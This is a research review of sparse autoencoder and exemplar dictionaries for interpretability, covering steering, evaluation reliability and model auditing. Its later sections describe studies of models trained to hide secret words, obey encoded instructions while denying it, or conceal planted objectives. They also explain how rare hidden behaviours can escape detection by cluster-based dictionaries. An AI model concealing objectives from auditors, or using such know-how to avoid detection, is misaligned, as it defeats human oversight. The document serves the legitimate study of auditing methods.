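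Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a limit on what observed activations can reveal about interventions. Suppose an edit moves activations in a direction in which the observed ones never differ. Two models could then agree on every observed activation and still respond to the edit in opposite ways, and no statistic computed from the observations could tell them apart. An average of centred activations avoids this extreme case. But so does any free atom if the data vary in every dimension, and the theorem doesn't promise that observations reveal the effects of other edits. (In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions, but they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, which can span only ten dimensions.)

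Guo and colleagues also used free SAEs on four language models to test how well observations predict the effects of interventions. One prediction came from a linear probe, which fits the relationship between an atom's score and the model's output across prompts. The other came from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activation. When removing an atom had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe often predicted no change because it read only the last token, and those predictions were counted as wrong.

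Gradients predicted the effect of small steering steps almost exactly, but at five times an atom's largest observed activation, they were off by more than half for most atoms. The small-step predictions were accurate because gradients include information about the rest of the model. An archetypal SAE builds its atoms from activations alone, so anchoring doesn't supply that information.

### Steering with groups of neurons

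Semi-NMF, an older factorization method, can produce features that steer better than those of SAEs. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to the neurons in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. They used only 200 sentences, written by a language model about 20 concepts, and most of their dictionaries had 100 atoms.

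They compared these atoms with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B, and with 100-atom SAEs they trained on the same sentences. Another baseline, difference-in-means, takes the average activation for sentences about a concept and subtracts the average for neutral sentences.

In the detection test, a language model described each feature and wrote five sentences that should activate it and five that shouldn't. The score is the logarithm of the feature's average similarity to the first set divided by its average similarity to the second, so a positive score means the feature responds more to its own concept. More than 75% of semi-NMF features had positive scores. As a group, they scored about as well as features from the public SAEs or better, and higher than features from SAEs trained on the same sentences as semi-NMF.

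To test steering, Shafran and colleagues gave the model the opening words "I think that" and amplified one feature while it continued the text. They tried seven strengths in both directions, for 112 continuations per feature. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency, and they kept the best combined result. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs at every layer and often matched or beat difference-in-means. Its scores were still low, averaging 0.10 at the first layer of Llama and 0.45 at its best layer.

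The comparison with SAEs has limits. Training SAEs on the same sentences was difficult with so little data, and many of their atoms were either almost always active or never active. The public SAEs were trained on the MLP's output rather than its neurons.

This experiment doesn't test anchoring either, because semi-NMF atoms are signed sums of activations and needn't lie in the hull. Shafran and colleagues also keep only the largest 1% of each atom's entries and zero the rest, which ties the atom to a small group of neurons but probably makes it less like a complete activation. Keeping 10% instead probably brought atoms closer to real activations, but it lowered the steering score at every layer they tested, from 0.45 to 0.34 at the best layer.

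The starting point explains much about stability, but it made little difference to steering here. Training that started from k-means averages gave a steering score of 0.47 at the best layer, against 0.45 from random values, and took fewer than half as many steps.

Difference-in-means is the baseline most like an anchored atom, because it is computed from averages. Shafran and colleagues think it did worse in early layers because the averages still contained unrelated concepts from the sentences. Critics of anchoring expect the same problem in anchored atoms.

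They also found that the shared and specific parts of a concept can have different effects. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons that all seven weekday features share raised the model's scores for every weekday by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Monday raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores for all the other days. An average of Monday activations would contain both groups of neurons, so it would probably raise the scores for every weekday. Isolating Monday requires subtracting the shared part, either with free atoms or by centring.

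### What random dictionaries can do

Comparing anchored and free dictionaries is informative only if the scores depend on having the right atoms, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that common scores often don't depend on this. Korznikov and colleagues trained some SAEs whose atoms had to stay close to random starting directions and others whose atoms couldn't move at all.

Their causal test edits facts about places. To change the country of Paris, a program copies some atom weights from the activation for Tokyo into the one for Paris, after learning which weights to copy. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as its language. The score is the average of two parts, one for making the intended change and one for leaving other attributes alone. These are the results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

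| Atoms | Explained variance | Finding a concept with one atom | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Within cosine 0.8 of a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen at random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Frozen at random directions with the data's spread | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Atoms kept near their random starting points edited facts as well as fully trained atoms did, but they almost certainly didn't point along the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that, with about 74,000 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any atom could reach a given direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The editing test copies many weights at once, so atoms that don't match the model's features can evidently combine to make the intended edit.

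The last two rows come close to a test of anchoring. Giving random atoms the same overall spread as the data raised explained variance by 0.14 but didn't improve editing. The same comparison at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B gave similar results. But this is a weak form of anchoring, because the atoms share only the data's general shape and needn't be close to any particular activation.

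Fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the frozen and restricted ones in 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The test has little room to show differences at layer 19 and on Llama, where every score was between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it leaves all the other attributes alone. One frozen dictionary on Llama explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for its trained counterpart.

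Any comparison of anchored and free dictionaries needs frozen baselines. RA-SAE's atoms start at k-means averages of the activations, so its natural baseline is a dictionary of those averages left untrained. If that dictionary edited facts as well as the trained one, the test would show no benefit from training the atoms.

### Correct atoms that never respond

An atom can point in the right direction and still fail to detect its feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs with 128 atoms on a small artificial model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Because the features are known, Bal could switch on one feature at a time, remove the best-matching atom and see which outputs changed.

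In the better SAE, all 22 features had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.90. For two of them, the cosine was above 0.999, but the atom was never active when the feature was present, so removing the atom changed nothing. Each of these two features pointed in the opposite direction to another feature, and the SAE had learned one atom for the pair. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, so the atom counted as a match for both features, but it responded to only one because SAE weights can't be negative.

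Adding such an atom with a negative weight did produce the other feature. In one case, it moved that feature's output 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. Someone could therefore use the atom to steer that feature but not to monitor it. A comparison that accounted for sign would have exposed the problem.

An atom can also stay inactive because other atoms fill the k available places. In a worse SAE, Bal found an atom that had a cosine of 0.92 with its feature but never became active for it. According to the abstract, up to 77% of matched features were inert, but this figure comes from an early run and covers all 22 best matches, including poor ones. Of the 17 inert atoms in that run, only the one at 0.92 had a cosine above 0.90. In a later run of the same set-up, 3 of 18 good matches were inert, all because of opposite pairs.

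Anchoring can't prevent either failure, because it constrains only the atoms, and the encoder determines when they are active. A pair of opposite atoms would solve the problem of opposite features, and both free dictionaries and dictionaries anchored to centred data can contain such pairs.

Bal also examined a public SAE for GPT-2 small, estimating the directions of 83 concepts from averages over a few prompts. Only seven concepts had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the estimated direction, and one of those atoms was never active for its concept. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models.

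### Testing anchored atoms directly

In their main experiments, Fel and colleagues measure reconstruction, stability and similarity to known directions, but they don't steer a model with individual atoms or remove them. Their claim that anchored atoms are more causally faithful therefore rests on the argument about dormant pathways.

The steering experiment with mixtures of factor analyzers comes closer to a direct test. Moving an activation towards a centre (an average of activations) mostly worked better than adding an SAE feature. But the two methods differed in both the vector and the operation. Moving an activation part of the way towards a centre keeps it between two points in the hull, while adding a vector can take it far outside. A fair comparison would use the same operation with both kinds of vector.

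For a direct test, researchers would train four dictionaries on the same centred activations, with the same size and k: an archetypal SAE, a free SAE that starts from the same k-means averages, a free SAE that starts at random, and the frozen averages themselves. They would fix a list of concepts in advance, use gradients on one set of prompts to choose an atom for each concept, and intervene on another set. Because atoms differ in length, the researchers should scale the edits to change the model's predictions by the same overall amount, as Shafran and colleagues did. They would then measure the effect on the intended concept, the side effects, and the distance from each edited activation to the nearest real one.

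If the argument for anchoring is right, the archetypal atoms should do better than free atoms with the same initialization, especially in strong edits. Edits that land closer to real activations should also have fewer side effects. If the free atoms do equally well, any advantage over an ordinary SAE comes from the initialization, not the constraint.

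## Labelling concepts and auditing models

A feature that the model uses helps an auditor only if someone can tell what the feature means. Building atoms from real activations should make their meaning easier to find, because people can look up the inputs that produced those activations, but few experiments have tested this directly. In audits of models with known secrets, it also matters where the auditor gets the activations for the dictionary.

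### How features get their labels

Since a dictionary has thousands of atoms, language models usually do the labelling. One model reads the inputs on which a feature has its largest weights and writes a description. A second model is given only the description and predicts where the feature is active in other texts. The feature's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether such scores are reliable. They took features from SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored them repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They compared four scores. Simulation measures how well the description predicts the feature's weight on each token, and detection how well it separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. Fuzzing checks individual marked tokens,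 and purity checks whether the strongest activations all fit the described concept.

The table gives the reliability of each score on Pythia-160M, meaning the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that every feature keeps the same score whichever procedure is used.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
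| The collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| The random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| The model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a description changed its simulation and detection scores little. Drawing new examples from the same collection of texts changed scores so much that simulation and purity scores carried almost no lasting information about a feature.

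Repeating the draw and averaging the scores can help in some cases. If a single draw has reliability ρ, the average of n draws has reliability

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Detection has ρ = 0.18, so it takes averaging about 14 draws to reach 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues treat as good. The estimates for simulation and purity are so close to zero that averaging would hardly help.

Averages over many features hide the problem. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But when features were ranked by simulation, detection or purity score, the top ten on one draw of text overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random sets of ten would. Reading only a dictionary's ten best-labelled features is therefore roughly the same as reading ten chosen at random.

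On both models, the four procedural choices together also explained more of the variation in every score than the SAE's architecture did. Matryoshka and standard SAEs on Pythia-160M differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing. To show that anchored atoms get better labels, a study would therefore need to use the same texts and describing model for both dictionaries, with repeated draws.

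Human judges avoid some of these problems, but their judgments depend on the task. In *Line of Sight* (2025), expert raters looked at inputs that activate features of LLaVA-NeXT, an image-and-text model. They found both SAE features and single neurons highly interpretable, with SAE features only slightly ahead, which leaves little room for a better dictionary to show an advantage. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes two harder tasks. Participants study the images and heatmaps for a feature, then either click where they expect it to appear in a new image or describe it in their own words. The clicking task is useful because participants can't get it right with only a vague impression that the top images belong together.

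### What archetypal dictionaries offer a reader

Fel and colleagues give examples to support their claim that archetypal atoms are meaningful. In a dictionary of 16,000 atoms for DINOv2, one atom responds to the shadows of dogs. Another responds to barbers but not to their customers, and a third to the edges of petals. They also found groups of related atoms, including one for hand positions and one for the undersides of things as different as zebras and aeroplanes.

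These striking examples don't show what share of the 16,000 atoms a person could understand. Free dictionaries produce striking examples too, such as the Golden Gate Bridge atom in Claude 3 Sonnet. The closest thing to a comparison is a figure showing the five most important atoms for rabbits in each kind of dictionary. RA-SAE has separate atoms for ears, face, body and paws, and Fel and colleagues judge the free TopK atoms to be less distinct. They made that judgement themselves, for one class, and report no study with human participants. They also suggest that DINOv2 uses the shadow atom to estimate depth, but they didn't test this by intervening on the atom.

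*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compares several types of SAE with the human-chosen concepts used in concept bottleneck models, which recognize a list of named concepts before they classify an image. Archetypal SAEs had better F1 scores, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs covered more of the named concepts. This is modest evidence that archetypal atoms match well the human concepts they do capture, and that an unconstrained dictionary may capture a wider range.

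An archetypal atom can also be traced back to its inputs only indirectly. Each of the 32,000 reference points for DINOv2 summarizes about 7,800 of the 250 million activations from ImageNet, and an atom may average several reference points. That is too many image patches for anyone to inspect, so people look at the top examples, as they do for a free atom. Those examples depend on the encoder, which the archetypal constraint doesn't cover.

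The averaging weights offer a second way to label an atom. A reader could look at typical patches from the clusters with the largest weights and compare them with the atom's top examples. If the clusters show dogs and the top examples show shadows, the label needs more work. An unconstrained dictionary has no such list of clusters, though a reader can still search for the activations nearest to an atom.

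### Exemplar Partitioning in full

Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning goes further, because it attaches each entry of the dictionary to a single activation and the prompt that produced it. The method has four steps:

1. Take a sample of activations and compute a centre μ, which is approximately their average. From then on, subtract μ from every activation and scale the result to length one.
2. Measure the distances between pairs of activations in the sample, and choose a percentile p of these distances as the threshold. With p = 10, about a tenth of the pairs are closer together than the threshold.
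3. Go through a long stream of activations. If an activation is within the threshold of its nearest exemplar, it joins that exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar.
4. Stop when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplar.

Distance here means one minus the cosine similarity. Without the centring in step 1, the offset that all activations share would make every pair look similar.

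The exemplars stay fixed. Rumbelow found that if each region is represented by the running average of its members instead, some regions drift towards the overall average and take in most of the stream. The program still records each region's average for later use, so each region has two candidate atoms, the observed exemplar and the average.

The percentile p controls the size of the dictionary. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, p = 10 gave 203 regions and p = 1 gave 20,295. Building a dictionary takes little compute because nothing has to be trained. A dictionary of 5,796 regions at layer 20 took 3.6 million activations, about 1,100 times fewer than it took to train the Gemma Scope SAE it was compared with.

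However, the result depends on the order in which the activations arrive. Suppose three activations lie on a circle at 0, 20 and 35 degrees, and the threshold is 25 degrees. If they arrive in that order, the first becomes an exemplar, the second joins it and the third starts a new region. (The activation at 20 degrees is now closer to the new exemplar than to the one it joined, so a later lookup will assign it to the other region.) If the activation at 20 degrees arrives first, the other two join it and there is only one region.

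Rumbelow measured how much regions change with data order by building five dictionaries from differently ordered streams at each of three resolutions, then matching their region averages with the Hungarian algorithm. Regions with many members that point in similar directions were the most stable. Rumbelow ranked regions by the number of members times the squared length of their average direction, and the top fifth had average matched cosines of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom fifth. Using observed atoms therefore doesn't remove the seed dependence found in SAEs, but a single run is enough to predict which regions will vary most.

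### Averages detect concepts better than observations

AxBench, a public benchmark, tests whether a method can tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Rumbelow used its 500 concepts for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. Each concept comes with 144 texts for choosing a detector and 72 for testing it, and half the texts in each set contain the concept.

Rumbelow scored each text against an atom by taking the highest cosine similarity between the atom and any of the text's token activations. For each concept, Rumbelow chose the atom that best separated the first set of texts and used it as the detector on the second. The results are AUROC scores, which give the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing would get 0.5.

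| Regions | Region average as atom | Single exemplar as atom |
|---|---|---|
| 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

The best-matching feature of a free SAE with 16,384 atoms, chosen in the same way, scored 0.911. The best dictionary of averages did better than the free SAE, and most of the dictionaries of real activations did worse.

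The averages also beat the real activations at every resolution, by up to 0.105. A simplified example may explain why. Suppose every activation in a region is the sum of the concept's direction and an unrelated part of the same length, and all these parts are at right angles to each other. A single activation then has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. In the average of 20 such activations, the unrelated parts mostly cancel, and the cosine rises to 0.98. Here the average is a better detector of the concept than any single activation, even though its cosine with each of the 20 is only 0.72.

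A dictionary of exemplars taken from the data was worse at picking out named concepts than a dictionary of averages. Yet the exemplar dictionary has a perfect OOD score of zero, because each of its atoms is an observed activation. This is a problem for using closeness to data as a measure of quality. The advantage of anchoring in this test came from averaging activations and subtracting the centre, which brings a region's average close to a difference-in-means vector. Difference-in-means, computed from labelled texts for each concept, scored 0.946.

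The benchmark is also a limited test of what a dictionary contributes, because these concepts can largely be identified from vocabulary alone. A classifier that only counts words, trained on the labelled texts, scored 0.931. The concepts do come from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope features, though, which should have favoured the SAE. Rumbelow didn't include archetypal SAEs, and the two methods differ in how they score a text as well as in their atoms. The results therefore show that averages can work well as labelled detectors, but not that a hull constraint would improve an SAE.

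### What one region per activation leaves out

Exemplar Partitioning describes each activation by a single region. With 203 regions, this takes at most 7.7 bits per token, and much of the information in the activation is lost. Rumbelow measured the loss by training classifiers to predict properties of a text, such as its topic, sentiment or language, from how often its tokens fall into each region. With 203 regions, the classifiers were 82% as accurate as those using the full activations, and with 20,295 regions they were 90.5% as accurate.

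These percentages are inflated because guessing already gets many answers right. The classifier on full activations was right 95.9% of the time, so the larger dictionary's 90.5% of that is an accuracy of about 87%. If guessing is right half the time, the larger dictionary kept about 80% of the full-activation classifier's improvement over guessing, and the smaller one kept about 62%.

Results were worse for editing. When Rumbelow used the 203-region dictionary to change one attribute of a place or person while keeping the others, the score for making the intended change was about 0.06 out of 1. The dictionary assigns a single region to an activation that contains a city, its country and its language, so there is no separate part for each attribute that could be replaced.

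A region's label describes only the heaviest feature that its members share. To distinguish ten colours in five languages and four grammatical roles, a dictionary of regions needs 200 entries, one for each combination, while a dictionary of directions needs 19, one for each colour, language and role.

The distances to other regions contain some information about lighter features. In Rumbelow's experiment with prompts that named two colours, the nearest region matched the final colour and the second nearest matched the colour in brackets. But the distances don't provide a decomposition, and a reader would have to know to check the second-nearest region.

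The two kinds of dictionary also pick out different concepts. Rumbelow compared the 100 tokens that scored highest on each region average with the 100 on which each Gemma Scope SAE feature was most active. With 20,295 regions, only 6.7% of the SAE features had a close match among the region averages. An auditor would therefore see a different list of concepts depending on which dictionary they used, though this comparison doesn't show which dictionary is more accurate.

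### Finding a hidden word

Auditing methods can be tested on models with a planted secret. One set contains 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each retrained to hint at a secret word without writing it. For each model, Rumbelow built a dictionary from 500 hint-game conversations, using only the activations at two formatting tokens that open the model's turn. Rumbelow then ran the original model on the same conversations and marked a region as a candidate if it contained activations from the retrained model but none from the original.

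To label a candidate, Rumbelow ranked the whole vocabulary by similarity to the region's average. The secret word ranked first for at least one candidate in 12 of the 21 models, and in the top four in 17. For "book" and "song", the top words were related ones, such as "novels" and "musicians", which brings the number of models with a recognizable clue to 19. Rumbelow found nothing useful for "rock" or "salt" at any layer tested.

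The candidates could be listed without knowing the secret word, but Rumbelow used it to choose which candidate to report, which a real auditor could not do. When Rumbelow looked only at the two regions where the retrained model's activations most outnumbered the original's, the secret word was among the top four in 13 of 21 models. Rumbelow also gave the words from the top region to a language model and asked it to guess the secret word. This helped for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but hurt for "chair", where the top region was about "Sure" and "OK", and for "flag", where the model often guessed "banner".

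Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared other methods on models of the same kind. They trained hint-giving models with three secret words, a model that obeys encoded instructions without admitting it, and models that act on the user's gender while denying that they know it. A smaller language model served as the auditor and was given one exchange with the secretive model, plus whatever the method being tested had extracted.

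Two of the methods read the model's activations. The logit lens treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and lists the words the model would predict from it. The SAE method uses public free dictionaries and ranks features by their average weight on selected tokens times log(1/f), where f is how often the feature is active in general, so features that are active everywhere rank lower. The auditor then gets descriptions of the top features or the words closest to them.

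On ordinary prompts, both methods improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same information from the original model mostly didn't help, so the useful information came from the retraining. Words worked better than feature descriptions, which were broader and varied in quality. An earlier study of hidden-word models, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), also found the logit lens somewhat better than SAEs, and suggested that the logit lens may simply suit one-word secrets.

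When the auditor asked for the secret directly, methods that needed no access to activations did best. An auditor that wrote the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue found the encoded instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time. The SAE and the logit lens helped less, because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, which leaves little trace of the secret in its activations. Almost no method uncovered the hidden words through direct questions.

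Rumbelow's results look better than these, but the tests differ too much for a ranking. Rumbelow drew on 500 conversations per model, while Cywiński and colleagues' auditor had a single exchange and one guess. Training also matters. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained their hint-giving models only on conversations about the secret. This left such a strong trace in the activations that methods of this kind worked unrealistically well, so they later mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. Rumbelow doesn't say whether the 21 models' training included this unrelated chat.

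The dictionary's contribution is also unclear. In many of the 21 models, the secret appeared in a region with around 300 members, so it was a dominant pattern at those two tokens. A simpler baseline might have worked about as well. It would subtract the original model's average activation from the retrained model's and rank the vocabulary by similarity to the difference. Comparing the two methods would show whether dividing the activations into regions adds anything.

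### Audits of planted objectives

A hidden objective is harder to find than a hidden word because it may affect only some conversations. Cywiński and colleagues trace the usual test to Samuel Marks and others, who in 2025 trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Auditors then tried to discover the objective, using SAEs among other tools.

*AuditBench* extends this to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, and uses AI agents as the auditors. The agents did best overall with tools that only exchange text with the model, as long as they followed a fixed routine for using them. SAEs and other tools that read activations gave some benefit beyond ordinary prompting for some models. The raw SAE output was too long and noisy for the agents, so the developers had to filter it in several rounds. Results also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour, with models trained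 on synthetic documents being easier to audit than those trained on example conversations.

These audits used free dictionaries, so they can't show whether anchored ones would do better. They suggest that much of the difficulty is in selecting a few relevant features from a long list. An archetypal SAE with the same number of active atoms would produce an equally long list.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* shortens the list by comparing the suspect model with others. The method first trains one free dictionary of 65,536 features on four language models together. It then predicts the suspect's activation h from the features z that are active in the four reference models, and keeps what is left over:

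r = h − Dz

Here D is a set of atoms fitted to the suspect model. A second, smaller dictionary describes only the remainder r, so it doesn't use atoms on anything the reference models can account for.

The test used Mistral and Qwen models with three planted objectives: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. A feature for the planted objective ranked first on the list in all six combinations of model and objective. By comparison, the best such feature for Mistral ranked twelfth in an SAE trained on the suspect model alone and ninth in a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on two models at once.

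In this experiment the auditor already knew which prompts brought out the objective. The lists rank features by how much more active they are on those prompts than on harmless ones, and the second dictionary came from conversations in which the objective appeared. The result shows that a good comparison can isolate a mechanism once somebody has noticed the behaviour, but the experiment did not test whether an auditor could notice it.

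### Which activations the dictionary comes from

If an auditor builds a dictionary from ordinary text, the dictionary may not capture a rare behaviour. Fel and colleagues note that k-means, which they use to get reference points, captures the most frequent patterns in the data. This method can therefore miss rarer patterns.

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 activations with three entries each. The first entry is always 10. The second is 1 for the half that come from formal text and −1 for the half that come from casual text. The third is 0 except in ten activations, five formal and five casual, where a hidden behaviour raises it to 4.

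With two clusters, k-means can separate formal from casual text or the hidden behaviour from everything else. Splitting a group into parts of n₁ and n₂ points, with averages a distance d apart, reduces the squared error by

n₁n₂d² / (n₁ + n₂)

For formal and casual text, this is 5,000 × 5,000 × 4 / 10,000 = 10,000. For the hidden behaviour, it is 10 × 9,990 × 16 / 10,000, or about 160. K-means therefore separates formal from casual text. The cluster averages are (10, 1, 0.004) and (10, −1, 0.004), so the hidden behaviour's coordinate has fallen from 4 to 0.004.

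A strict archetypal SAE can only average these two points, so all its atoms have 0.004 as their third entry. Centring doesn't help, because the average activation also has 0.004 there, so subtracting it leaves zero. The relaxed version would need a correction of length 4 to reach the activations with the hidden behaviour. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, because k-means would still run on data with the same proportions.

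A third cluster would capture the behaviour in this example, because nothing else is left to separate. Real activations, however, differ in hundreds of ordinary ways that compete for clusters. With 32,000 reference points, some average of them could probably still point in the hidden direction, but no atom would start near it, and ten activations in 10,000 would provide little training signal to move one there. A free SAE would get the same weak signal, but its atoms can move towards the hidden direction without needing a reference point that contains it.

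K-means would give the hidden behaviour its own cluster if the behaviour appeared in more than about 670 of the 10,000 activations, because separating it would then reduce the error more than separating formal from casual text. An auditor can raise the count by collecting activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour, as the hint game does for the secret words, but this requires a suspicion about which prompts to try.

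Exemplar Partitioning depends less on frequency, because an activation becomes an exemplar if it is far enough from the existing exemplars, even if it is the only one of its kind. In the example, after centring, the activations with the hidden behaviour are about 76 degrees from the nearest ordinary ones, so the first of them would start a new region at any threshold below that angle. If the behaviour raised the third entry to only 0.5, the angle would be about 27 degrees, and a coarse dictionary might put these activations in an existing region.

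The behaviour also has to appear in the activations before construction stops. The 203-region dictionary for Gemma-2-2B used about 344,000 activations, so a behaviour that occurs once in a million activations would have had roughly a 29% chance of appearing among them. The 20,295-region dictionary used 15 million, in which the same behaviour would be expected to appear about 15 times.

Comparing the suspect model with a trusted one helps rare regions stand out. However, a test that flagged every activation outside the trusted model's convex hull would be useless, because nearly every new activation lies outside the hull of earlier ones. Rumbelow's rule instead uses distance to look for regions that the original model never enters. It works better with more activations from the original model, because a region can also be empty by chance.

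Any such comparison misses what the suspect and the reference have in common. If the original model already had the behaviour before retraining, its activations would fall into the same regions as the retrained model's, and none of those regions would look new. The atlas also misses anything that all its reference models share. The dictionary left 53% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained when Qwen was one of the four reference models, and 73% when it was the suspect. The unexplained 73% included a group of features about emergency powers and suspending the media during unrest. If the reference models had been trained more like Qwen, these features might have counted as normal.

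One could combine anchoring with this kind of comparison by averaging the remainders r instead of the activations. The atoms would still come from observed data, and the subtraction would have removed much of what the suspect model shares with other models. If k-means were run on the remainders, most clusters would no longer reflect ordinary differences, such as that between formal and casual text, as long as the reference models also represent those differences.
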